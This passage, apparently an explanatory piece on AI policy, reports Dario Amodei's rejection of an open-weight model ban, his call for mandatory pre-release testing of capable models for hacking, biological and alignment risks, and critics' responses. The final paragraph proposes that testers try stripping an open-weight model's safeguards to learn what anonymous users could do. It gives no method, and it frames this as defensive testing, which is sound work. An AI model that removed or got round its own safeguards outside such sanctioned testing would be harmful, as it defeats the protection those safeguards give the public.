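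Amodei did not sign, and in a reply that Anthropic published three days later, he denied ever wanting a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the people who plan attacks are rarely legitimate American businesses. Critics of mandates make the same point about laws that bind only the companies willing to obey them.

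Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that some critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of trying to hobble competitors. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals, but its own models would have to pass the same tests.

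A rule based on tested ability would cover a model trained efficiently enough to use fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Amodei admits that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would make China safer too.

Testing before release could also reduce the risk from some of the people no regulator can find. If testers tried to strip an open-weight model's safeguards themselves, they would learn what anonymous hobbyists could do with the model, and the developer could still withhold the weights.
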